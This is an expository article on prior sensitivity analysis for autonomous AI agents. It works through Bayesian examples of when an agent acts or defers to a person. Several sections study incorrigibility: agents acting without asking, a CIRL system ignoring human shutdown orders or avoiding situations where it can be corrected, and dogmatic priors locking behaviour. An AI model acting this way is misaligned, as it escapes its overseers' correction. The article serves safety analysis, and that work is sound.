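# Prior sensitivity analysis as a check on autonomous decision-making agents

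## Priors, decisions and the idea of a sensitivity check

Prior sensitivity analysis is a method in Bayesian statistics for finding out how much a conclusion or decision depends on the beliefs someone held before looking at the data. The analyst repeats the calculation with other, about equally defensible starting beliefs and notes whether the answer changes. Statisticians developed the method to check analyses made by people. It could also be used to check software agents that make decisions on their own, since an agent that weighs uncertain outcomes also starts from beliefs that its data did not supply.

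### From a prior to a decision

Suppose the unknown quantity is θ. The prior, p(θ), is the set of probabilities that an agent or analyst assigns to the possible values of θ before seeing the data at hand. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the data x if a particular value of θ is the true one. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The result is the posterior, the probabilities after the data. The denominator p(x) only rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

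A decision also requires a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be for each value of θ. Averaging this loss over the posterior gives the action's expected loss, and the standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, follow the statistician Leonard Savage in treating this as the rational way to decide, but point out that the rule assumes perfect precision in the prior and the likelihood, which nobody has.

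For example, an AI agent that maintains software might have a change ready, which it can either apply itself or hand to a person (deferral). Applying the change is worth 1 if all goes well and -99 if it causes an outage, while deferral is worth 0. Loss is the negative of worth. If θ is the chance of an outage, applying the change is worth (1 - θ) - 99θ = 1 - 100θ on average, so the agent should apply it only if its posterior mean for θ is below 1%. Its evidence is a record of 50 earlier changes of the same kind, none of which caused an outage.

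The usual priors for a probability like θ are beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), with density proportional to θ^(a-1) (1 - θ)^(b-1) and mean a/(a + b). They are convenient because observing r outages in n changes updates Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + r, b + n - r). One can read the prior as imaginary past data with a outages in a + b changes. If the n observed changes cause no outages, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n).

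The agent needs values for a and b. If it has no particular information, two standard choices are the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, and the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near the two ends. Textbooks describe both as "uninformative".

| Clean changes | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
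| 10 | 8.33% | 4.55% | hand over under both |
| 50 | 1.92% | 0.98% | hand over under uniform, act under Jeffreys |
| 75 | 1.30% | 0.66% | hand over under uniform, act under Jeffreys |
| 99 | 0.99% | 0.50% | act under both |

After 50 clean changes, the uniform prior gives 1/52, so the agent should hand over. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/51, so it should act, even though the record, likelihood and loss are the same in both calculations. The results differ until the 98th clean change, when the uniform prior gives exactly 1% and the agent is indifferent. From the 99th on, acting is better under both priors. At 50 changes, the case for handing over is stronger, because acting loses about 0.92 under the uniform prior and gains only about 0.02 under the Jeffreys prior.

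### Why no default prior settles it

Theory does not pick out a single right prior for an agent that knows nothing. Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed the attempts to find one in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, and assumed that "noninformative" has no unique meaning. Harold Jeffreys, for whom the second prior is named, came to think of such priors as conventions, comparable to units of measurement. His own rules give different priors for θ. For a quantity confined to a bounded interval he used a constant density, which gives the uniform prior. His general rule of 1946, which has the advantage of giving the same answer whatever scale one uses for θ, yields Beta(0.5, 0.5). Kass and Wasserman concluded that trusting any default is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

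The problem is particularly bad when a record contains no failures. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. As they lowered a in the symmetric prior Beta(a, a) from 1 towards 0, the upper 95% point of the posterior fell from 1.8% to arbitrarily near zero. In the software example, the agent should act under any symmetric beta prior with a below 50/98, or about 0.51, and hand over under any with a above it. Researchers still disagree about which default prior is best. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favour the uniform prior among the uninformative ones.

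Winkler and colleagues would object to choosing between these two priors, because both put half their probability on values of θ above 0.5. Nobody who deploys software believes that an ordinary change is as likely as not to have an outage rate above 50%. They advise basing the prior on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they took the older agent's known risk of 0.15% as the prior mean, added a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, and obtained a posterior mean of 0.022%. When they kept that prior mean and varied the prior's strength (a + b) from 1 to 5,000, the upper 95% point never exceeded 0.4%.

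This is good advice, and it will often settle the disagreement. If comparable changes elsewhere cause outages 0.5% of the time, an agent using a beta prior with that mean should act after 50 clean changes, however strong the prior is. But if the comparable rate is 2%, the agent should act when the prior counts for fewer than 50 imaginary changes and hand over when it counts for more. The decision then depends on how comparable the other changes are, which somebody still has to judge.

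Choosing the cautious prior does not always solve the problem either. In the software example, the uniform prior is the cautious one because it leads to a higher estimated outage rate. Winkler and colleagues describe a case where such caution goes wrong. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using a deliberately high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. Using the posterior mean of that rate, from a prior they assessed with medical experts, it was 5.3%. The high estimate looked conservative but made the disorder seem less likely. Which direction is safe depends on the decision, so a pessimistic default built into an agent would protect it in some tasks and mislead it in others.

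### When data overwhelm the prior

The usual Bayesian reply to worries about priors is that enough data will make them irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version of this claim in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, two agents with different priors who watch the same stream of data will come to agree in their forecasts of all future data, provided that one agent's prior gives positive probability to every event that the other's does. Abraham and Cadre (2004) showed in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* that, under suitable conditions, the excess loss from using one prior in a set when another was right falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. One condition is that every prior density in the set must be bounded, and bounded away from zero, near the true value of the parameter θ.

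The prior can still affect the conclusions when a condition of these results is not met. The most obvious case is too little data, as with the 50 changes. An agent's hypotheses may also leave out a possibility altogether. If its prior gives probability zero to changes that fail only on the last day of a month, no record will raise that probability.

Rare events are more troublesome, because the number of failures matters more than the number of trials. As long as there are no failures, the posterior mean under the uniform prior stays about twice the mean under the Jeffreys prior, whether after 50 changes or 50,000. (The Jeffreys density also grows without limit as θ approaches 0, and a very reliable system has θ close to 0.) Ten outages would shrink the gap to about 5%, but nobody wants to wait for that many. The worse the possible accident, the more clean changes it takes before the two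 priors favour the same action. If acting is worth 1 - Kθ, the agent needs more than K - 2 clean changes to act under the uniform prior and more than K/2 - 1 under the Jeffreys prior. With K = 1,000, the priors favour different actions from the 500th clean change to the 997th.

Some quantities cannot be identified from the data, however much there is. Suppose the monitoring system detects only a fraction d of outages. The record then depends on the product θd, and a million clean entries show that this product is small but not whether outages are rare or the monitor misses most of them. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because it concerns forecasts of what the agents will observe. Two agents can therefore agree perfectly about future log entries while permanently disagreeing about how often outages occur.

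Finally, an agent's actions affect what it observes. Suppose an agent learns nothing about its own changes from those a person applies. An agent with the uniform prior hands over the 51st change, gets no new evidence, and so hands over every later one. An agent with the Jeffreys prior acts, and if all goes well it soon has 99 clean changes, which would be enough for an agent with either prior to act. The two agents no longer have the same data, so the theorem does not apply to them. An agent that counted the value of what it would learn might act sooner, but how much it expects to learn also depends on its prior.

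### How the check developed

Watson and Holmes trace the idea of testing a decision against departures from a working prior to papers by Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good, both in 1952. Even the founders of the subjective school, who hold that a prior is a person's opinion, saw the need for such tests. Bruno de Finetti wanted to know "what happens changing in a reasonable neighbourhood the assumed initial opinion". Savage admitted that many judgements of probability are vague.

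James Berger made this into a research programme. In 1984 he explicitly assumed that nobody can specify a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. Robust Bayes addresses this problem by carrying out the analysis with a class of priors, written Γ, instead of a single prior. The class is usually centred on the prior actually in use, called the base prior. The analyst reports the posterior range, which runs from the lowest to the highest value that the quantity of interest takes as the prior varies over Γ. *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) surveys work on diagnostics, classes of priors and likelihoods, computation, and interactive ways of questioning experts.

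Interest then declined, which Watson and Holmes attribute mainly to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that draw samples from a posterior too complicated to calculate directly. These methods let analysts fit much more flexible models, including hierarchical ones, in which the parameters of a prior have their own priors, so restrictive assumptions seemed less of a concern. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, give the same explanation but suspect that it "may constitute a wishful reinterpretation of the past". They add that the mathematics of robustness quickly became intractable. Simulation also left open how much the conclusions depend on the prior, because it produces the posterior only for the prior the analyst chooses, and a hierarchical model still has a prior at the top.

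By 2015, Watson and Holmes saw grounds for a revival of sensitivity analysis, because data sets had become too large and complex for carefully built models and popular approximate methods were misspecified by design. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to AI agents, whose beliefs nobody wrote down as a model.

### Prior, likelihood and loss

The prior is only one of the inputs that can be wrong. Rios Insua and Ruggeri (2000), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis*, gave the field the task of measuring the effect of the prior, the loss and the model together. In practice, the prior got most of the attention. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2010), in *Some thoughts on the Bayesian robustness of location-scale models*, counted only one contribution on the likelihood and a few on the loss in the 2000 volume. They also stress that the result of testing one input depends on what is assumed about the others.

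The agent's decision in the software example also depends on the likelihood and the loss. The likelihood treats the 50 changes as independent. If they came in pairs that would succeed or fail together, they would provide only as much evidence as 25 independent changes. The posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior would then be 0.5/26, or 1.92%, the same as under the uniform prior with 50 independent changes, and the agent should hand over. Changing the loss can remove the disagreement between the priors. If the loss from an outage is 49, the agent should act under both priors, and if it is 199, the agent should hand over under both.

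An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot separate these inputs. An agent that acts after 50 clean changes may hold the Jeffreys prior and count an outage as -99, or hold the uniform prior and count it as -49. Robert and Rousseau cite the general result behind this, Herman Rubin's 1987 finding that in Bayesian decision theory the prior, the likelihood and the loss matter only through their product. They conclude that all three should be tested for robustness.

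More data can sometimes reduce disagreement over a prior, but it may not reduce disagreement over a loss function. Abraham and Cadre consider choosing the height of a dam when the planners know the costs of construction and flooding only roughly. After 100 simulated flood peaks, the best height ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 metres, depending on the loss function. Further observations would leave the gap at about 5 metres, because the loss functions favour different heights even when the flood distribution is known exactly.

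### What the check could do for an agent

The check could do two jobs for an autonomous agent. It could flag decisions that would change under another defensible prior, so that a person can look at them. In the example, it would flag the 50-change decision but not the 10-change or 99-change decisions. It could also limit the agent to acting only when every prior in the set favours acting. With these two priors, the agent would then wait for 99 clean changes. If the Jeffreys prior is the better one, waiting forgoes about 0.02 per change at first and nearly 0.5 by the end. The wait may also never end, for the reason already given, unless someone lets the agent's changes go ahead under supervision and records the results.

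Both jobs take the same four steps. The first is to find out what prior the agent is using, which is simple when a programmer specified it and much harder when it is implicit in the behaviour of a trained neural network. The second is to choose Γ, which might be a short list of named priors or every prior within some distance of the base prior. Γ must include the serious alternatives, but if it includes every prior, almost any decision will look fragile. The third is to compute the posterior range and check whether it crosses the point where the best action changes, which is 1% in the example. The fourth is to set a rule for cases where it does, such as deferring, collecting more data, or taking the action whose worst expected loss over Γ is smallest.

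## Which decisions of an agent can turn on its prior

A deployed agent may make thousands of decisions a day, and most of them would be the same under any reasonable prior, so using the check well requires knowing which decisions to test. The decision in the software example depended on a failure rate, which a long enough record would reveal. Other beliefs are harder to correct, such as beliefs about what would happen if the agent did something it has never tried, what people want from it, and what other agents will do. Theorists have worked out cases of each kind in which the prior determines the action.

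### Beliefs about the environment

The clearest results concern AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But it makes no errors of reasoning, so if it behaves badly, the prior is the first thing to check.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Its universal prior gives each of them positive weight, usually in proportion to 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI uses these weights to average over all environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It is optimal in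 the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

The length of a program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer. There are infinitely many such machines. An environment with a very long program on one may have a very short program on another, so the choice of machine determines the prior.

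For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities two universal machines assign to any sequence of data differ by at most a constant factor. Switching machines therefore adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence. This is the strongest form of the claim that data overwhelm the prior.

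Trained predictors have a weaker guarantee than ideal Bayesian ones. A model trained perfectly to predict sequences from many environments would predict like a Bayesian whose prior matched the training mix. Its total squared error in an environment with prior weight w would be at most of order log₂(1/w). *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that if training falls short of perfect by η bits, the error can grow by an amount of order η/w. If w is one in a million and η is 0.01, log₂(1/w) is about 20 and η/w is 10,000. Averaged over the training mix, the extra error is only of order η, so a test drawn from that mix could miss the problem.

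Even perfect reasoning does not protect an agent that acts from a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed priors that make AIXI perform badly, which showed that no invariance theorem can hold for it.

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that it reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the modified machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing them on. All masks are equally likely, so for every environment that rewards the first action at some step, another with equal weight rewards the second. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer broke ties. Experience does not change this, because the mask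 for past steps gives no information about the next one.

The dogmatic prior is more worrying, because it can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number.

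While the agent follows π, both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it observes, so by Bayes' rule their relative weights never change. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as π's expected value is above ε.

This proof puts nearly all the weight on the threat, but a much smaller weight can stop an agent from deviating when it has little to gain. Suppose staying with the current policy earns 0.80 per step and deviating would earn 0.82. A rival hypothesis makes the same predictions about staying but says that any deviation ends all reward. If the rival has weight w, deviating is worth 0.82(1 - w), which is below 0.80 once w exceeds 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. An agent that starts with 2.5% on the threat will never deviate, and after a million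 steps the weight will still be 2.5%, because the two hypotheses agree about everything the agent observes. The agent still predicts its observations accurately, so the results about prediction do not rule out this failure.

Such a small weight is enough to keep the agent on its old policy only because the punishment is permanent. Suppose instead that the agent had 10,000 steps left, and that by deviating it could lose 100 steps of reward, after which it could return to the old policy. It would then stand to gain 200 units of reward or lose 80, and should try deviating unless the weight on the threat exceeded about 71%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a general result of this kind. If all of an agent's hypotheses are finite environments in which it can get from any state to any other, and its planning horizon keeps growing, it learns to act optimally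 whatever weights it started with.

Dogmatic priors are hard to dismiss as ones nobody would choose, because it is unclear what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their examples unnatural. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs. A dogmatic machine can pass this test. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine, and the ordinary machine can imitate it with a short program if the dogmatic policy is simple, such as doing nothing. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines a prior over the machines themselves and finds that it leads back to the same class of priors.

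The agent can stop exploring even when its prior isn't rigged. Leike restates a theorem of Laurent Orseau that for every Bayes-optimal agent of this kind, there is an environment in which its expected reward eventually stays half a unit below the best achievable. At some point the agent's current strategy does well enough that it expects to lose more reward than it gains by exploring further, so if something better becomes available later, it never discovers it.

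Evaluating an agent under its own prior will not reveal a fault in that prior. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior, and that some priors give nearly the top score to an agent that does nothing.

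The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly shrinking threshold. Optimistic agents act on the most favourable hypothesis the data still allow. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which explores more often the more it expects to learn and has a stronger guarantee if its planning horizon is bounded.

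These guarantees are less reassuring where mistakes are permanent. A Thompson sampler that assigns the threat a probability of 2.5% would draw the harmless hypothesis 97.5% of the time and deviate almost at once. If the threat is real, the agent will then receive no further reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assumed that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any agent certain to become optimal in every computable environment must keep trying everything until it has either destroyed itself or permanently lost the ability to destroy itself. For a real agent, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities too. The guarantees do not count either outcome as failure, because no action is better than any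 other in a trap with no way out, so every action there is optimal. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead.

Sometimes even exploration is impossible. Leike gives an example of Hutter's with two possible environments. In the first, one action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has observed anything, so learning cannot help, and if it chooses wrongly it never receives any reward.

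### Beliefs about what people want

An agent that works for people also needs a prior over their preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how this prior affects the agent's willingness to accept correction. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that this setup describes any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human.

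If π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[π(U) U] - max(E[U], 0)

For a person who always decides correctly, Δ is the smaller of the expected harm the person would prevent and the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off. If the action could be good or bad under the robot's prior, both are positive and the robot should wait. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, Δ falls to zero.

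In practice, a small difference in the prior can change whether an agent asks before acting, because asking takes time. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and -10 otherwise, and the delay from asking reduces the payoff by 0.05. Acting without asking is worth p - 10(1 - p). Asking a reliable person is worth p - 0.05, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad. Asking is therefore better when 10(1 - p) exceeds 0.05, or p is below 0.995. At p = 0.99 the agent gains 0.05 by asking. At p = 0.999 it would lose 0.04, so it acts without asking.

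Most people would describe priors of 0.99 and 0.999 as "almost certain", and it takes a lot of evidence to tell them apart. If the agent asked every time and was never refused, it would need about 330 approvals before the data favoured 0.999 over 0.99 by 20 to 1. An agent that starts at 0.999 never asks, so it never collects this evidence and would have to learn of its mistakes in some other way, such as through complaints.

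The decision also depends on what the agent believes about the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² E[π'(U)] - |μ| Pr(C)

Here π'(U) measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's real worth, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting only if the person tends to approve the better actions. In the numerical example, suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. At p = 0.99, the agent should stop asking once e exceeds about 4.6%. A check that varied only p could miss this threshold.

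Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Overconfidence makes it hard to correct, while too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, especially if it has many actions to choose from. A designer therefore has to get the prior about right and can't just make the agent very uncertain about everything.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers designer errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In its first example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, the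 risky action is actually worth -50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up.

Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. Hard-coding obedience to the instruction raises the achievable value to 0.9. But the problem returns if the system can avoid the situation where the human can give the instruction.

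Carey's worked examples all use the sign error, but Carey adds that trivially modified versions would show the same problem with a wrong prior. In the first example, suppose the system has the correct values and assigns probability q to the bad case. It prefers the risky action when q is below 1/52, or about 1.9%. The human then orders the safe action. If the system assumes that 0.5% of orders are wrong, this order multiplies its odds on the bad case by 199, so a system that started with a probability below about 1 in 10,000 will still take the risk. Repeated orders would eventually lead it to choose the safe action, unless its prior was exactly zero, but in this example the damage happens after the first order.

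Carey also examined a proposed safeguard in which the system first obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Suppose the system cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, scores its predictions as perfectly accurate, and then performs the bad action indefinitely. A sensitivity check that used only the agent's own categories would also miss the difference between the two actions.

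Carey's answer is a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the prior is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the original game more realistic by letting the human and the agent see only part of the situation. It uses a small set of specified reward functions to make the agent accept correction. The agent still works from a posterior over possible situations, so it needs a prior.

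### Beliefs about other agents

If agents built by different organisations have to bargain with each other, a difference between their priors can cause trouble even when both priors are reasonable. Suppose one agent demands resources from another and threatens serious damage if it refuses. The threatening agent may have committed itself to carrying out the threat, or it may be bluffing, and the target cannot tell which. The target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 from the damage, so it should give in if it assigns a probability of more than 10% to the commitment being real.

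The threatening agent wants to commit only if the target will give in. Suppose it thinks the natural prior probability that a commitment is real is 15%, and commits because it assumes the target uses the same prior. The target's prior is in fact 5%, so it refuses and the agent carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had used 5%, the agent would not have committed, and if both had used 15%, the target would have given in. Any shared prior avoids the damage, though the target would much prefer the lower one.

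This is the prior selection problem. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games in which players have private information, avoids it by assuming that the players share a prior. Separately trained agents have no particular reason to share one. Testing either agent's own estimate may not be enough, because the threatening agent knows whether it has committed, and its decision depends on what it assumes about the target's prior. A check has to vary that assumption as well.

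The organisations could agree on a prior in advance, or on a rule for calculating one from data that both agents can see. Averaging the priors that the agents report would work less well, because the target has a reason to understate its own. Even with an agreed prior, the agents may differ about what game they are playing, and they also need to cope with partners whose beliefs they do not know.

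The agents' forecasts can converge with experience if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the other agent's actual behaviour. Such priors are hard to design because each agent's behaviour depends on its predictions of the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) constructs a universal prior with this property for idealised agents. But convergence takes many observations, and an agent may face a serious threat only once.

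The agents described by Meulemans and colleagues also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which gives the prior another way to affect behaviour. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability s should, on this reasoning, cooperate if s is above two thirds. Before the first meeting, s comes from the prior. Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior gives more weight to worlds whose agents resemble each other, because such worlds have shorter descriptions.

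### Signs that a decision needs checking

Starting from the stakes, someone can often recognise which decisions could depend on an agent's prior without knowing that prior. Suppose an option gains G over the alternative if the belief behind it is right and loses L if the belief is wrong. The option is worth taking only if the probability that the belief is wrong is below G/(G + L).

| Option | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Highest acceptable probability of being wrong |
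|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without asking a reliable person | 0.05 | 9.95 | 0.5% |
| Applying the software change | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Taking the risky action in Carey's game | 1 | 51 | 1.9% |
| Deviating from a policy that works | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2.4% |
| Refusing to give in to a threat | 10 | 90 | 10% |

When the possible loss is much larger than the gain, the decision depends on differences between small probabilities. Two sensible priors can then easily lead to opposite decisions, as with the outage rate.

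Irreversibility matters because it makes the loss large. If the software agent could undo a bad change within a minute, so that the loss from an outage was 4 instead of 99, it could accept an outage risk of up to 20%, and both priors would lead to the same decision after 50 clean changes. An irreversible step also leaves the agent no chance to use what it learns from that step.

The remaining sign that a decision can depend on the prior is a lack of feedback. A reviewer can ask whether the agent, after taking its preferred option, would observe anything different if its belief were wrong. An agent that keeps to its old policy would not. If the agent would observe a difference, and the mistake would do little harm, the reviewer can leave the agent to learn.

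The agent should not be the only judge of these signs, because its estimates of stakes and reversibility come from the beliefs in question. The review must also cover options the agent rejected, because a dogmatic agent causes no incidents or alarms, and a system that examines only proposed actions would never look at it.

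## Finding out what an agent's prior is

Once someone has picked a decision to test, the checker needs a prior to vary. Some agents have a prior written in their code. If a programmer gave the software agent a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for the outage rate, the checker can replace it with Beta(1, 1) and run the calculation again. A large language model has no such line of code. It will estimate an outage rate if asked, and it treats some changes as riskier than others, but whatever produces these judgements is spread over billions of numerical weights, so the checker has to infer the prior from the model's answers and actions.

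### The agent's prior and the designer's prior

The checker also has to decide whose prior to look for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer who builds an agent and chooses whether to deploy it. The prior in its model covers how the environment responds to actions, what state it is in when the agent arrives, and which reward function represents the designer's preferences. Earlier work usually treats such a prior as the agent's initial beliefs, but this paper treats it as the designer's.

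They reason that the designer chose the agent's prior, like every other part of the algorithm. Scoring the agent by that prior makes little sense, because the prior is part of what the designer wants to evaluate. They would judge the agent by the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

In the software example, an agent with the Jeffreys prior would act after 50 clean changes, while a designer with the uniform prior would expect that action to lose 0.92. The check therefore needs both the agent's prior, to find out whether varying it would change the action, and the designer's prior, to measure how much that change matters.

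The designer's prior can be vague too. Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the facts, from specification uncertainty, which comes from not having spent the time to write down something one could in principle write down. In their model, a designer's uncertainty about their own preferences is entirely specification uncertainty. For example, a designer might value an outage at -99 after five minutes' thought and at -49 or -199 after a week, and the best action after 50 clean changes depends on the value. The designer might settle on a value by thinking longer, but a longer log would not help.

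### Asking for the prior

One way to find an agent's prior is to ask what outage rate it would estimate after a hypothetical record. Asking for its estimate before any record wouldn't distinguish a uniform prior from a Jeffreys prior, because both have a mean of 50%. After a record of 50 changes without an outage, an agent with the uniform prior would estimate 1.92%, and one with the Jeffreys prior would estimate 0.98%.

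If the agent's beliefs follow a beta distribution, two such answers are enough to recover it. Let m₀ be the agent's estimate with no record and m₅₀ its estimate after 50 clean changes. Then

a + b = 50 m₅₀ / (m₀ - m₅₀)

An agent that puts the chance of an outage at 2% with no record and 1% after 50 clean changes has the prior Beta(1, 49). This prior is equivalent to having seen one outage in 50 changes. The agent should then answer 0.5% after 150 clean changes in total. If it answers 0.1%, no single beta prior fits all three answers, and a checker who varied the prior's parameters a and b would be testing a prior the agent does not have.

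Another way to find the prior is to watch what the agent does. Suppose acting is worth 1 - Kθ, where θ is the probability that a change causes an outage and K is the loss from an outage. An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior is then indifferent between acting and not acting after aK - (a + b) changes without an outage. A checker could vary the stated K, count how many such changes the agent needs to see before it acts, and solve for a and b. But this only works if the agent weighs outages as instructed, because different pairs of prior and loss function can lead to the same choices. Asking the agent for its probabilities avoids this problem if it reports them faithfully.

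Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, asked language models for rankings instead of numbers. In the medical part, each question presented two of three claims and asked which was more likely. The three claims were that COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use, or an unnamed "exposure X" increases the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer. Three pairs of claims, two orders, nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims made 162 comparisons. Yang did the same for claims about elections and about military conflicts.

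Yang then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each claim j a strength s_j such that

Pr(j chosen over k) = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + exp(s_k))

All four models tested ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely. They also rated manipulation as more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in that year's US election, and decisive success as more likely for Turkey against Cyprus than for China against Taiwan. Only GPT-5.6 Sol departed from the expected order, by ranking a conflict between two unnamed states last.

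Varying the wording and order makes this a reasonable test of whether a ranking is stable, but it does not measure how probable the model thinks each claim is. Suppose a model prefers alcohol in all 54 comparisons with vaccination. Yang adds half a win in each direction to keep the estimates finite, so this pair taken alone would give a difference in strength of ln(54.5/0.5), or about 4.7. The figure would be the same whether the model's probabilities were 51% and 49% or 90% and 1%. The comparisons can show which claim the model considers more probable, but the software decision depends on whether a rate is above 1%. Including events of known probability, such as drawing the one marked ball from 100, would help relate the strengths to probabilities.

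The comparisons are also a weak test of coherence, meaning whether the beliefs fit together as probabilities should. Comparing three claims can reveal only one kind of inconsistency, a cycle in which the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. A stricter test would be to ask the model for the probability of a claim and of its denial in separate sessions, then check whether the two add up to one. Yang cites work by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues as further evidence that language models hold strong and consistent beliefs, but an agent can rank claims consistently and still have no usable probability for any of them.

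### The same data under different descriptions

Yang ran a matched-evidence test to find out whether these beliefs affect decisions. The agents received identical numbers under three descriptions that differed only in their labels.

| | Medicine | Elections | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 20,000 health records | 12,000–16,000 reporting units | 843 historical cases, expert assessments and simulation runs |
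| Question | Does the exposure cause pharyngeal cancer? | Did manipulation move the margin by more than 0.5 points? | Is the attacker's decisive success more likely than not? |
| Description that goes against the prior | COVID-19 vaccination | United States | China and Taiwan |
| Neutral description | Exposure X | Country X | States A and B |
| Description that fits the prior | Alcohol use | Venezuela | Turkey and Cyprus |
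| True value | Odds ratio of 1.8–1.9 | 0.9 points | 58% |

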